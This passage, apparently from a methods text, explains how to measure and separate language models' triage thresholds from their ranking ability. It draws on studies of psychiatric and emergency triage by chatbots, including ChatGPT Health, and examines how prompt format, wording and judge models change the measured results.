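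Changing the curve does not solve the problem. A logistic curve through the same two points crosses at 116 percent. If the horizontal axis shows the log-odds of accuracy, which have no upper limit, the logistic crosses at 98.9 percent. That number looks reasonable but also depends on the choice of formula. The data show only that the model hands over more than half of its decisions at both accuracies tested.

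A bound is the right thing to report in such cases. If a third model, C, refuses the woman with arthritis in all 100 runs at 40 hours, its threshold for her is above 40 hours, and its true approval rate at that step is probably below 3 percent. Dong and colleagues gave bounds for models whose fitted crossing points lay outside the range of the questions. Even among the 21 models with well-determined crossing points, nine never answered yes at least half the time at any score. Their crossing points came only from the fitted curve, so Dong and colleagues relied only on the sign of the crossing point and the ranking of the models.

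Ordinary logistic regression fails when a model gives the same answer every time, or when it refuses every run up to 20 hours and approves every run from 25, because the best-fitting coefficients are infinite. In the second case, the threshold lies between 20 and 25 hours, and the evaluator can add cases at 21, 22, 23 and 24 hours. Firth's correction adds a mild penalty that keeps the coefficients finite. Benson and colleagues used it where a severity level had no referrals, and *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing* used it in case a model always chose the safe option. The correction is useful for comparing conditions, but if a model never switched its answer, any threshold it produces comes from the penalty and the formula.

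A response curve may also be nearly flat. Since *τ* is the intercept divided by the slope, small fluctuations can move the crossing point a long way when the slope is close to zero. Dong and colleagues estimated a crossing point only when the slope was at least 0.15 and the standard error was no more than 2 points on their scale. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* gives no interpretable threshold for OLMo 2, whose answers hardly changed with the stated probability. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) sorts its fits into tiers by reliability, and some fits support a conclusion about the direction of a bias but not its size.

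An extreme case can help explain why a model never switches. If C also refuses someone who needs nursing day and night, it may be ignoring the hours or refusing every claim of this kind, and a longer ladder is unlikely to help. If it approves that person, the evaluator can extend the ladder to 60 or 80 hours and look for the threshold there.

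## Separating a model's threshold from its ability to rank cases

A ladder of cases locates the threshold for a single yes-or-no decision, but most triage scales have four or five levels. A model can do badly on such a scale by ordering the cases well but switching levels too early or too late, or by confusing serious cases with mild ones. An operator can often correct misplaced thresholds by rewriting the instructions or reinterpreting the answers, but neither helps much if the model orders the cases wrongly. For yes-or-no answers, *d′* and *c* separate these two faults. The cumulative-link model does the same for scales with several levels.

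### One slope and several boundaries

Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) explain the model with a survey question about whether the government should fund stem-cell research. The four possible answers range from "definitely not fund" to "definitely fund". In the model, each person's opinion is a point on a continuous scale, and three boundaries divide the scale into the four answers. If opinions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the boundaries on either side of "probably not fund" are at −1 and 1, then 68 percent of people give that answer.

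In triage, the continuous quantity is how urgent a case looks to the chatbot. Number the levels from 1 (routine) to 4 (emergency) and let *x* be the urgency of the case according to the reference answer. For a given chatbot,

P(*Y* ≤ *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ*ⱼ − *b* *x*)).

*Y* is the level the chatbot assigns, so the left side is the probability that it assigns level *j* or a less urgent one. *θ*ⱼ is the boundary between level *j* and the next level up. The slope *b* measures ranking ability, which is how strongly the answers follow the reference urgency. The crossing point *θ*ⱼ/*b* is the urgency at which the chatbot goes above level *j* half the time. The probability of exactly level *j* is the formula's value for that level minus its value for the level below.

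Three invented chatbots show what each part does. Each reads a case with *x* = 2, for which the reference answer is to see a doctor within a week.

| | Chatbot K | Chatbot L | Chatbot M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 4 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Crossing points | 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 | 1, 1.75, 3 | 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 |
| Answers "routine" | 12% | 2% | 32% |
| Answers "within a week" | 76% | 25% | 36% |
| Answers "within 48 hours" | 12% | 71% | 23% |
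| Answers "emergency" | 0% | 2% | 10% |

L and M both get this case wrong more than half the time. L ranks cases as well as K but has lower thresholds, so when it is wrong, it nearly always rates the case as too urgent. M has the same thresholds as K but a much flatter slope, and its wrong ratings are sometimes too urgent and sometimes not urgent enough.

To find out whether chatbots differ in their boundaries, their slopes or both, an evaluator fits several versions of the model to the same answers. The simplest version gives all chatbots one slope and one set of boundaries. Another gives each chatbot its own boundaries, and a third also gives each its own slope. Extra parameters always improve the fit a little. If they capture only noise, twice the gain in log-likelihood roughly follows a chi-squared distribution, whose average equals the number of added parameters. If twice the gain is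 far above that number, it means the chatbots differ in whatever the new parameters describe.

The cumulative link model cannot distinguish a change in how strong something seems to a rater from a shift in all the rater's thresholds. *Cumulative Link Models for Ordinal Regression with the R Package ordinal* (Christensen) includes an example in which nine judges rated the bitterness of wine on five levels. Ratings were higher, by 1.53 units on the model's scale, when the grape skins had been in contact with the juice. The fit is identical whether the wine tasted more bitter or the judges lowered all their boundaries by 1.53. The first explanation is the obvious one for wine, but not for a chatbot that rates everything as more urgent, because the chatbot may overestimate the danger or may act on less danger. Only a separate measure of its beliefs, such as its stated probabilities, could distinguish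 the two. "Threshold" in what follows therefore means the point on the reference scale at which the chatbot switches, whatever the reason.

### Fifteen chatbots and 112 psychiatric cases

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest application of this test to language models. Two psychiatrists chose 28 combinations of a presentation, such as psychosis or an eating disorder, and a main risk, such as violence or self-neglect. For each combination, GPT-5.4 wrote four cases, one at each level of urgency: routine care, assessment within a week ("intermediate"), assessment within 24 to 48 hours ("urgent"), and immediate assessment ("emergency"). One of the psychiatrists checked all 112 cases.

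Claude Opus 4.6 then turned the cases into messages that a patient or relative might send, including every fact needed for the decision. The median message length was 564 words. For each case, every chatbot read a message and definitions of the four levels, then chose one level. Six requests to two Grok models failed permanently, which left 1,674 answers.

The chatbots recognised 94.4 percent of the emergencies. They were right about 52.4 percent of the urgent cases, 46.2 percent of the routine ones and 19.6 percent of the intermediate ones, which is worse than guessing among four levels. Four chatbots got every intermediate case wrong. Of the 786 errors, 763 were too urgent. In the other 23, a chatbot put one of the 415 emergencies at 24 to 48 hours. None of the more than 1,200 answers about less urgent cases was therefore less urgent than the reference answer.

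These one-sided errors look more like L's than M's. As a more direct check, Weilnhammer and colleagues compared accuracy with Kendall's *τ*b, a rank correlation. It compares how many pairs of cases the chatbot and the reference put in the same order with how many they put in opposite orders, adjusting for ties. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. Across the 15 chatbots, *τ*b ranged only from 0.785 to 0.867, while accuracy ranged from 42.0 to 71.6 percent, and the two measures were only weakly related.

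A model can have a high rank correlation and very low accuracy. Suppose a chatbot moves every case up one level, except emergencies, which can't go higher. It gets only the emergencies right, so its accuracy is 25 percent. But it never reverses the order of two cases, and its *τ*b is 0.91. It isn't 1 because urgent cases and emergencies now share a label. Since merging levels lowers *τ*b a little, it isn't a pure measure of ranking ability. The cumulative-link model deals with this by estimating the boundaries and the slope together.

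Giving each chatbot its own three boundaries added 42 parameters (45 boundaries instead of 3) and improved the fit by a chi-squared value of 298.17, about seven times what noise would produce on average. Giving each chatbot its own slope as well added 14 parameters and improved the fit by only 12.24, less than the average for noise (*p* = 0.59). On these cases, the chatbots differed in where they switched levels, but there was no sign that they differed in how well their answers followed the reference urgency.

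The result for slopes is weaker than the one for boundaries, because a *p*-value of 0.59 doesn't prove that the slopes are equal. Confidence intervals for the individual slopes would show how large a difference the data allow. The narrow range of *τ*b suggests that any difference is modest.

Two of the chatbots also show why a single number can't describe how cautious a chatbot is. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 26 of the 28 routine cases at routine, while Llama 4 Maverick raised 22 of them to a higher level. But Gemini called 18 of the 28 urgent cases emergencies, while Llama called 2 of them emergencies. Llama has the lower threshold for telling people to see someone soon and the higher one for sending them to the emergency department. The wine example raises the alternative that a chatbot generally overestimates danger, but that would move all of its boundaries in the same direction, so it can't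 explain this contrast on its own.

### Missed emergencies and false alarms

Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. The correlation between the rate of missed emergencies and the average error in levels was −0.73. The seven chatbots that missed no emergencies averaged 0.44 to 0.65 levels too urgent, and the other eight averaged 0.27 to 0.52. These averages treat all steps between levels as equal, which they may not be. Still, one would expect this pattern if the chatbots ranked cases about equally well but used different thresholds.

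A threshold of this kind can also be adjusted. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) found that capable models changed their triage recommendations when the prompt stated how serious a miss was relative to a false alarm.

The trade-off between missed emergencies and over-triage isn't strict, however. Grok-4 missed one emergency while Qwen3-235B missed eight, and Grok-4 also over-triaged less. This doesn't necessarily mean that Grok-4 ranks cases better. Only the highest boundary determines how many emergencies a chatbot misses, while all three affect over-triage. Qwen's highest boundary was too high and its lowest was too low, so it missed more emergencies and over-triaged more.

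Qwen and Llama 4 Maverick made 14 of the 23 misses. All 23 came from only 9 of the 28 emergency cases. Seven of the 15 chatbots missed the case of a person with severe panic disorder who had eaten too little for five days, was badly short of sleep and couldn't stay safe without supervision. Five missed a case of delirium in a person with advanced dementia who was refusing food, fluids and critical medication.

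Weilnhammer and colleagues read the chatbot's explanation for each of the 23 missed emergencies. In 20 of them, the chatbot described a severe decline, a failure of self-care or serious continuing harm, but still chose 24 to 48 hours. Many of these explanations cited the absence of a suicide plan, violence or some other textbook sign of an emergency. A written explanation may not reflect what produced the answer, but the pattern fits the cases, since the main risk in 17 of the 23 was a worsening mental state.

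A difference in thresholds alone does not easily explain this. The only emergency Gemini 3.1 Pro missed was the person with panic disorder. It called 18 urgent cases emergencies, so it ranked this emergency below all 18, which the reference answers count as less serious. Lowering its threshold far enough to catch the case would probably make it call additional urgent cases emergencies. A chatbot can have an ordinary slope over all 112 cases and still misjudge one type of patient, so the slope test should be repeated within each type of case that has enough examples.

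A few of the misses were errors in labelling rather than judgement. Llama and Qwen both recommended immediate hospital care for a confused, hypothermic man found on a main road at night, but picked the 24-to-48-hour label. The chatbots rated their confidence as high in all 23 misses, so sending low-confidence answers to a clinician would have caught none of them.

### Relabelling the answers

If a chatbot's errors come from its thresholds, someone who knows how it uses its labels should be able to correct them. For each chatbot, Weilnhammer and colleagues looked for the rule that most accurately translated its four labels into the reference levels without reversing the order of any two labels. For example, a rule could translate "within 48 hours" as "within a week" and leave the other labels unchanged.

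With four labels there are only 35 such rules, which limits overfitting. None of them can correct a wrong ranking, because if a chatbot rates a mild case above a serious one, every permitted rule either keeps them in that order or gives them the same level.

The researchers fitted the rules to the chatbots' answers about messages written by Claude Opus 4.6, then applied the same rules to answers about new messages that GPT-5.4 had written from the same cases. Average accuracy across the 13 chatbots still available rose from 51.4 to 68.2 percent, a gain of 16.8 points (95 percent interval 10.8 to 22.5). All 13 became more accurate and none recognised fewer emergencies, although nothing in the fitting procedure was designed to prevent that.

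The gain from relabelling probably understates what better thresholds could achieve, because relabelling can merge levels but can't split them. GPT-5.4 labelled 21 of the 28 urgent cases as emergencies, and relabelling can't separate these from the real emergencies because they all have the same label. A chatbot with a different threshold might separate them.

But the test shows only that the rule transfers to new wording. The new messages described the same 112 patients, and the chatbots performed much as before. Their average accuracy changed by 0.8 points, and their individual accuracies on the two sets correlated at 0.957. A rule that happened to suit these patients would look just as good on the second set. A stricter test would fit the rule on 27 of the 28 groups, try it on the remaining group and repeat this for every group. Testing it on cases from a different author would be better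 still.

The effect of reinterpreting a model's answers also depends on the mix of cases. The benchmark has equal numbers at each level, which no real service does. Suppose a chatbot answers "within 48 hours" for 20 of 28 intermediate cases and 10 of 28 urgent ones. In the benchmark, reading that answer as "within a week" improves accuracy. In a clinic with three times as many urgent patients as intermediate ones, the chatbot would give that answer more often for urgent patients than for intermediate ones, so the same rule would lower accuracy.

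The best evidence on new people comes from a study of depression screening, *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*. Lin (2026) had 11 small open models rate 189 recorded interviews, and varied the prompt and the scoring to produce 880 "raters". Lin compared the ratings with participants' own answers to a standard questionnaire, on which 30 percent screened positive. In their typical set-ups, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B ranked people almost equally well. Given one person who screened positive and one who didn't, each model rated the first higher about 80 percent of the time. Yet out of 100 people, Qwen would flag 24 and miss 14 of the 30 positives, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss one.

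Lin then reset the cut-off of each reasonably good rater using 40 participants with known results, and tested it on the others. Setting each cut-off so that the share flagged matched the share of positives among the 40 raised average accuracy from 61 to 75 percent. So a threshold correction can carry over to new people from the same group. It didn't always carry over to a different set of interviews, which an automated interviewer had conducted and software had transcribed. There, subtracting the average error each rater had made on the first set over-corrected, and the typical rater flagged only 23 percent of participants when 34 percent were positive. With the matched cut-offs, the typical rater flagged 37 percent, which was closer.

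Resetting the cut-offs also left a good deal of disagreement. Two randomly chosen raters made opposite decisions about 40 percent of participants before the reset and 20 percent after it. Lin found much the same when reasonably good raters each had to select the same number of people, so that they could not differ in how many they flagged. The raters had similar ranking ability but ranked different people highest. The same could be true of the psychiatric chatbots. Their equal slopes and similar values of *τ*b mean that each agrees with the reference about equally well, but two chatbots could still disagree with each other about particular patients.

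### How much depends on the reference answers

These results assume that the study's labels are correct, but each label began as an instruction to GPT-5.4 to write a case at that level. To check the labels, Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 50 clinicians to rate summaries of the cases, and each case received five to eight ratings. On 62 cases, at least three quarters of the raters chose the same level. Another 48 were borderline, meaning that all the ratings, or all but one, fell on two neighbouring levels. Two clinicians agreed about a case 63.1 percent of the time, and a clinician and a chatbot agreed slightly less often, 58.2 percent of the time.

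The clinicians disagreed most about intermediate and urgent cases, and the chatbots did worst on the intermediate ones. Only six of the 62 cases with a clear verdict were intermediate, so the 19.6 percent accuracy at that level depends heavily on labels that clinicians often didn't agree with. The clinicians' clear verdicts were sometimes more urgent than the study's, and they moved 5 of 11 such cases from intermediate to urgent.

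The choice of labels changes how far off the chatbots' thresholds seem to be. For the 62 clear cases, 36.1 percent of answers were too urgent by the study's labels and 23.1 percent by the clinicians', so about a third of the apparent over-triage on these cases came from the labels. The remaining 214 answers that were too urgent still far outnumbered the 37 that were not urgent enough. Intermediate cases remained the hardest, with 28.9 percent accuracy.

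The same change raised the chatbots' measured rate of missed emergencies from 5.5 percent by the study's labels to 8.1 percent (35 of 430) by the clinicians' verdicts. The increase comes mainly from five cases that clinicians considered emergencies but the study had labelled as less urgent. The chatbots under-triaged these in 18 of 75 answers.

The clinicians' labels aren't clearly the better ones. Only 12 of the 50 raters had a specialty on record, and one of those was a psychiatrist. The raters spent less than two minutes on each case. Specialists might well set different thresholds.

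The comparison between chatbots is more reliable than the comparison with the reference. All the chatbots judged the same cases, so if Gemini calls 18 of them emergencies and Llama calls 2, they differ regardless of which labels are right. Judging whether either threshold is too low requires correct labels. Wrong labels also somewhat weaken the slope test, because they make every chatbot's answers follow the reference less closely. This flattens all the slopes and can hide real differences between them.

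The synthetic cases may also hide differences in the chatbots' ranking ability. The instructions to GPT-5.4 required facts that clearly justified the intended level, and each message had to include them all, so the cases are relatively easy to rank. Real people leave out the fact that matters or mention it in passing, and the chatbots might then differ much more. GPT-5.4 gained no visible advantage from having written the cases. It was among the least accurate of the 15 chatbots and rated 26 of its own 28 intermediate cases as more urgent than it had been told to make them.

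### When ranking ability affects the threshold

Researchers who study human raters use a close relative of the cumulative-link model, the many-facet Rasch model, which gives each rater a severity but assumes the same slope for all raters. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applied it to hate speech. Nine language models answered ten questions about each of several thousand social media comments that people had already rated. Scores from the models' answers ranked the comments in nearly the same order as scores from people's answers (rank correlation 0.916), but all nine models flagged content more readily than the median human rater.

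In 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question, the model's answers departed significantly from what its general severity predicted. All the models were more likely than predicted to call a comment hate speech, and they were mostly less likely to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. A model's threshold for the overall label would be a poor guide to its thresholds for the more specific labels.

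An analyst can also drop the assumption of equal slopes. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) sets the logarithm of the slope to the sum of a question term and a rater term, so a rater whose term is 0.69 higher has a slope twice as steep. This is worth doing when the models being compared vary widely in ability, because ability and threshold may then be linked.

Threshold and skill are linked among radiologists. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, estimated that less-skilled radiologists diagnose pneumonia at a lower threshold and that differences in skill explain 39 percent of the variation in diagnostic decisions. Their explanation is that radiologists consider a missed pneumonia worse than a false alarm, so those who are less able to tell which patients have pneumonia sensibly diagnose it on weaker evidence.

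The example of 1,000 patients with 100 emergencies, in which a miss costs 19 times as much as a false alarm, shows how large this effect can be. If *p* is the share of emergencies, the score at which an observer should switch is

*d′*/2 + (1/*d′*) × ln[(1 − *p*) × C_false / (*p* × C_miss)].

With *d′* = 2, that score is 0.63, and the observer raises about 240 false alarms and misses 8 emergencies. With *d′* = 1, it is −0.25, and the observer raises about 540 false alarms and misses 11 emergencies. Both observers send a patient in when the probability of an emergency exceeds 5 percent, so they weigh the errors the same way. The second raises more than twice as many false alarms only because its evidence is poorer.

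The psychiatric chatbots had similar slopes, so differences in ranking ability probably explain little of the variation among them. Such differences matter more when a hospital compares a small, cheap model with a large one. If the small model over-triages more, that may be the right policy given its weaker ability to rank cases. Raising its threshold until both models flag the same number of patients would make it miss more emergencies than the large one.

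## How question wording and answer format change the measured threshold

The psychiatric chatbots all read the same kind of message and answered with one of four labels. Changing the wording of the message or the format of the answer can make the same model appear to have a different threshold for the same patient. A 2026 dispute about ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched that January, shows how large this effect can be and how hard it is to identify the cause.

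### Two diagnoses behind a headline

For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) began testing the service two days after its launch. They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as vital signs or laboratory results. They ran each of these 60 cases under 16 conditions, which gave 960 answers. The conditions varied the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced an obstacle to care such as a lack of insurance, and whether family or friends played down the symptoms.

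Three physicians set the reference answers on the four-level scale that Linzmayer and colleagues later adopted. For half of the cases, the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels. One of these borderline cases, a calf that swells after long-haul travel, closely resembles the case of the man with the sore calf.

The exam-like prompt required the service to use only the information in the message, explain its answer in at most 150 words, choose one letter from A (monitor at home) to D (emergency department now) and state its confidence. The service had to choose even if it would normally ask questions.

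For emergencies, 33 of 64 answers (51.6 percent) under-triaged the case by recommending a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of the emergency department. Across all the cases with a single right answer, the under-triage rate was 9 percent. Pulse, in *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds*, told British family doctors that the service had under-triaged more than half of the cases it was given, but that rate applied only to the emergencies.

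The study's supplement shows that the 64 answers concern only four cases and two diagnoses. A 36-year-old has an asthma attack only partly relieved by four uses of an inhaler, and a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes has early ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Each patient appeared with and without measurements, under all 16 conditions. The service under-triaged the asthma in 28 of 32 answers and the ketoacidosis in 5 of 32. These rates differ so much that their average is a poor guide to how the service would triage a third diagnosis, however many times each case is run. One of the journal's reviewers added that the 16 conditions mostly left the answers unchanged, so the study contained far fewer than 960 separate tests.

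After the same reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the service on four textbook ones: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. It got all 128 answers right. Pooling all six diagnoses would give an under-triage rate of 33 in 192, or 17 percent. Neither this figure nor the main test's 52 percent is the true rate, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers chose. They also ran the extra test more than two weeks after the main one, and OpenAI may have updated the model in between.

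The contrast between the two groups of emergencies is more informative than either percentage. In its explanations, the service often named the danger and then noted that something worse was absent, for example that the asthma patient could still speak in full sentences or that the diabetic patient could still sip water. The psychiatric chatbots similarly cited the absence of a suicide plan. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the service recognises classic presentations but fails when the emergency lies in how the illness is likely to progress.

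The reviewer also asked whether other prompts or open-ended answers would give different results. In the published exchange, Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they had used a single template and had not tested other wordings. They had chosen the fixed format because it made scoring reproducible. They also argued that their tidy case descriptions represented the best conditions, so the error rate in real use was probably at least as high.

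### The same cases in four formats

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested these assumptions in two studies. They used general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because ChatGPT Health was not available in their region.

The first study used 17 original scenarios. Five models gave the right level of care in 63.6 percent of answers to exam-style prompts and 70.1 percent of free-text answers to plain patient messages. The largest effect appeared in an asthma scenario that each model answered 25 times in each format, with identical medical content. When the models had to choose a letter, Gemini 3.1 Pro never recommended emergency care, GPT-5.2 recommended it 4 times and Gemini 3 Flash 6 times. In free text, all three recommended it all 25 times. Two Claude models recommended it every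 time in both formats. No other single feature of the prompt, such as the word limit or the ban on questions, had a comparable effect.

The second study used the original 60 cases, without the reassuring remarks or obstacles to care. Six models were given the cases in four formats, which varied the wording and the type of answer independently. The wording was either the original, with its headings and lists of results, or a rewrite in a patient's own voice with the same facts. The answer was either a letter or free text, which two language models acting as judges then placed on the four-level scale.

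The first four rows of the table give the number of answers that recommended the emergency department. Where a cell has two numbers, the two judges read the same answers differently.

| | Original prompt, letter | Original wording, free text | Patient's voice, free text | Patient's voice, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 1 or 5 of 6 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
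| Asthma, with measurements | 12 of 12 | 5 or 6 of 6 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Emergencies under-triaged | 16.7% | 35.4% | 50.0% | 20.8% |
| Accuracy, all 60 cases | 81.8% | 80.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% |

Accuracy over all 60 cases varies by less than six points, but the under-triage rate for emergencies triples between the first format and the third. A tester could therefore report either an alarming or a reassuring number from the same models and patients.

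The 17 percent in the first column does not show that the original 52 percent was wrong. The fair comparison is with the matching versions of the four emergencies in the original data, where one of four answers was under-triaged, though that sample is very small. The models also differ. The original study's log lists GPT-5-mini as the model behind ChatGPT Health, and GPT-5-mini tends to choose the less urgent level in borderline cases. Part of the original figure may therefore reflect a high threshold for emergency care in that model.

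In the table, when the answer was a letter, prompts rewritten in the patient's voice gave slightly higher accuracy than the original prompt. This doesn't support the argument that tidy case descriptions make a model look more accurate than it is. But the rewrites kept every fact, and real patients leave facts out, so the argument may still hold for incomplete messages.

### Why the second study reversed the first

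Plain messages with free-text answers scored 6.4 points higher than the exam-style prompt in the first study but 3.1 points lower in the second. Fraile Navarro and colleagues give three reasons for the difference. The first study used different and often sparser cases, written by language models under a physician's direction. It also changed several things at once, since its plain messages dropped both the answer format and a background instruction to the model. Finally, free-text answers lose information when a judge assigns them to one of four levels, a step that letter answers don't need.

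The compression alone can't explain the reversal, because judge models scored the free-text answers in both studies. The differences between the cases probably matter more. The first study's diabetic patient had gone three days without insulin, was vomiting and was breathing fast, whereas the original patient was thirsty and mildly nauseated. A model is likely to tell the sicker patient to "go now", which any judge will class as an emergency. It may tell the milder patient to "go today, and sooner if...", which is harder to classify.

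An earlier version of the paper reported only the first study, and its title attributed the failures to evaluation format, "not model capability". In the later title, "not" became "not only". Fraile Navarro and colleagues narrowed the claim partly because the new results contradicted the idea that natural conversation restores performance, and partly because of a limit in the design. The model writes a new answer for each format, so the gap between free text and a letter may come from different advice as well as from different scoring of the same advice. The letter format also banned explanations, which the original prompt had required.

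An evaluator could separate these causes by letting the model answer freely and then asking it, in the same conversation, which letter matches its advice. If the model picks D but the judge read the advice as C, the scoring is wrong. If the model also picks C, but picks D when asked only for a letter, the format changed the decision.

In a companion study, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of three small open models to distinguish emergencies from other cases. The classifiers did this almost perfectly while a model was reading the case, whether it was then to answer with a letter or in free text. Just before the answer, they were less accurate in both formats, and for Qwen3-8B they did no better than chance. This fits with the format having its effect when the model selects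 an answer, not when it reads the case. But a classifier can find information that the model never uses, and altering the internal features that distinguish the formats barely changed the answers.

The direction of the effect also depended on the model. Free text raised the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B from 55.0 to 71.7 percent but lowered that of Gemma 3 12B from 81.7 to 71.7 percent. The 4B model's errors came largely from the order of the options. When the letters followed the order of urgency, it repeatedly chose a visit within a few weeks where 24 to 48 hours was right. When the researchers assigned the options to the letters in the 23 other possible orders, its accuracy rose to 69.8 percent. A tester who used only the usual order would have reported a high threshold for urgent care that was mostly a result of that order.

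If a change of format raises the threshold in some models and lowers it in others, no single correction factor can convert results from one format to another. The tester has to run the same cases in formats that differ by one feature at a time, and shuffle the answer options. The main estimate should come from the format closest to actual use, which is free text for a chatbot that talks to patients and forced choice for software that files each case under a code.

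### How scoring turns advice into an error

In free text, the six models fairly consistently told the ketoacidosis patient without measurements to check glucose and ketones at once, to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or impossible to get. The judges were instructed to score the main recommendation and ignore the contingencies. The scale has no level for "be seen today", which falls between "within 24 to 48 hours" and "now", so the judges often rounded it down, and the answer counted as a missed emergency. All the free-text misses in the patient's voice were of this kind, one level below the reference answer.

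In a keyword count, 60 percent of free-text answers made more urgent care conditional on something the model didn't know. The share was higher for the four emergencies, at 34 of 48. These counts probably overstate how often a model left the decision open, because a keyword search can also pick up firm advice followed by a routine warning to seek care if symptoms worsen. For the small open models, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues had judges apply a fifth label, "deferred", to answers that committed to no level. Both judges used it for at most 4 of 60 plain patient messages per model, and the deferred answers explained little of the gap between formats.

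A conditional answer can give an evaluator more information about a threshold than a letter category can. For example, "Go to the emergency department if your glucose is above 250" gives the glucose reading at which the advice changes. Two models' answers may both be categorized as C but give different readings, and recording the condition along with the category preserves that difference.

The table shows that results can depend heavily on the judge. Of the six free-text answers to the original wording of the ketoacidosis case, one judge classed one as sending the patient to the emergency department, while the other classed five that way. Across all four emergencies in that format, the under-triage rate was 46 percent according to one judge and 25 percent according to the other. The two judges disagreed on only 11.5 percent of answers across all 60 cases in the patient's voice, but disagreement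 tends to occur near the boundary between levels, where answers are most informative for estimating a threshold.

Question wording also matters when people check the judges' labels. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave a physician 24 free-text answers, deliberately over-representing difficult ones. The physician's labels matched at least one judge's on only 14 of the 23 answers that could be compared. The researchers then asked two separate questions about 15 contested answers. The physician agreed with at least one judge every time on what the model had literally recommended, but when asked what it should have recommended, made a choice that fell within the reference answers for only 6 of the 15. Much of the apparent misreading was therefore a disagreement about medicine. The audit can't supply an error rate for the judges, because it used one physician and a sample chosen for difficulty,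 but it does show that auditors need to answer the literal question separately.

Linzmayer and colleagues, who found less over-triage and more under-triage in conversation than in multiple choice, ran a larger audit in which two people labeled 132 conversational answers. The two people agreed with each other on only 73.3 percent of the answers. The judge model agreed with them on between 74.8 and 83.8 percent, so by this measure it was as good as a person.

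Agreement rates also don't show the direction of errors. A judge that agrees with people on 90 percent of answers about emergencies can lower the measured emergency sensitivity by 10 points if it rates all the other answers as less urgent than people do. The audit should therefore report, for each model, how often the judge rates an answer as more urgent than people do and how often as less urgent. Simple software should be checked in the same way. In a side experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues first used a program that couldn't handle formatting marks in the answers, which made models that used these marks falsely appear to over-triage.

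### Reassurance, tone and other details

The original study's other prominent result is an odds ratio of 11.7 for remarks by family or friends that played down the symptoms. It applies only to the borderline cases and covers any change from the service's baseline answer, in either direction. Such changes occurred in 8 of 240 answers (3.3 percent) without a remark and 32 of 240 (13.3 percent) with one. The odds ratio comes from a statistical model that compares answers within the same case. The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 4.5.

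Only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care. Even if all eight changes without a remark were towards more urgent care, so were at least 11 of the 32 that followed a reassuring remark. If the remarks had simply raised the threshold for urgent care, nearly all of those 32 changes would have been towards less urgent care. In the cases with a single right answer, the remarks had no clear effect, and under-triage was slightly lower with them (13.4 percent) than without (17.9 percent). The data are stronger evidence that borderline answers were unstable than that the service took the family's word.

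Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that another model, Claude Opus 4.6, recommended the emergency department less often when the prompt included a remark from the family. They gave it the original prompts for the two emergencies without measurements, in all 16 conditions. It recommended the emergency department in 13 of 16 answers without a remark and in 3 of 16 with one. GPT-5.2 recommended it in all 32. Because the emergency department is the top of the scale, Claude's answers could only become less urgent, but a drop this large is hard to attribute to chance.

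A model may be right to take such remarks into account, since a relative who has seen the patient may know something, and patients themselves understate or exaggerate. *BayesBench* (2026) presents the same symptoms as told by an accurate patient, one who plays them down, one who exaggerates them and one fixed on a self-diagnosis. Models did not reliably use their guess about the patient's style to adjust the urgency. A tester who wants to know whether remarks shift the threshold or only make the answers less consistent should include some that suggest more urgency and some that suggest less. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) gives an example with matched questions about treatments, in which the patient's family says either that a treatment worked well or that it didn't.

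The effects of details that should not matter are easier to interpret. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race or gender, but their estimate for race is too imprecise to rule out a large effect. The odds of under-triage for Black patients could have been anywhere from half to more than seven times those for white patients. Normal laboratory results had an inconsistent effect on the banner that directs suicidal users to a crisis line. Adding them reduced the banner's appearances from all 16 answers to none in one scenario, but increased them from 7 answers to all 16 in another.

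*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of rewording, compared five models with ten physicians. It changed or removed the patient's gender in written cases, or made the tone more colourful or more hesitant. The models and physicians then decided whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed a visit, and whether they needed a test or referral. On the unchanged cases, GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the physicians, at 91.7 against 90.5 percent. A colourful tone cut GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9.

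A language model wrote the rewordings, so some may have altered the medical facts. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority decision was the same before and after rewording. Averaged over all four kinds of rewording, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points, Qwen2.5-32B 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B 14.2. The physicians gained 0.8, but this comparison is biased in their favour because the selection removed the cases where their majority decision changed. It is safer to conclude only that several models changed their decisions on cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same.

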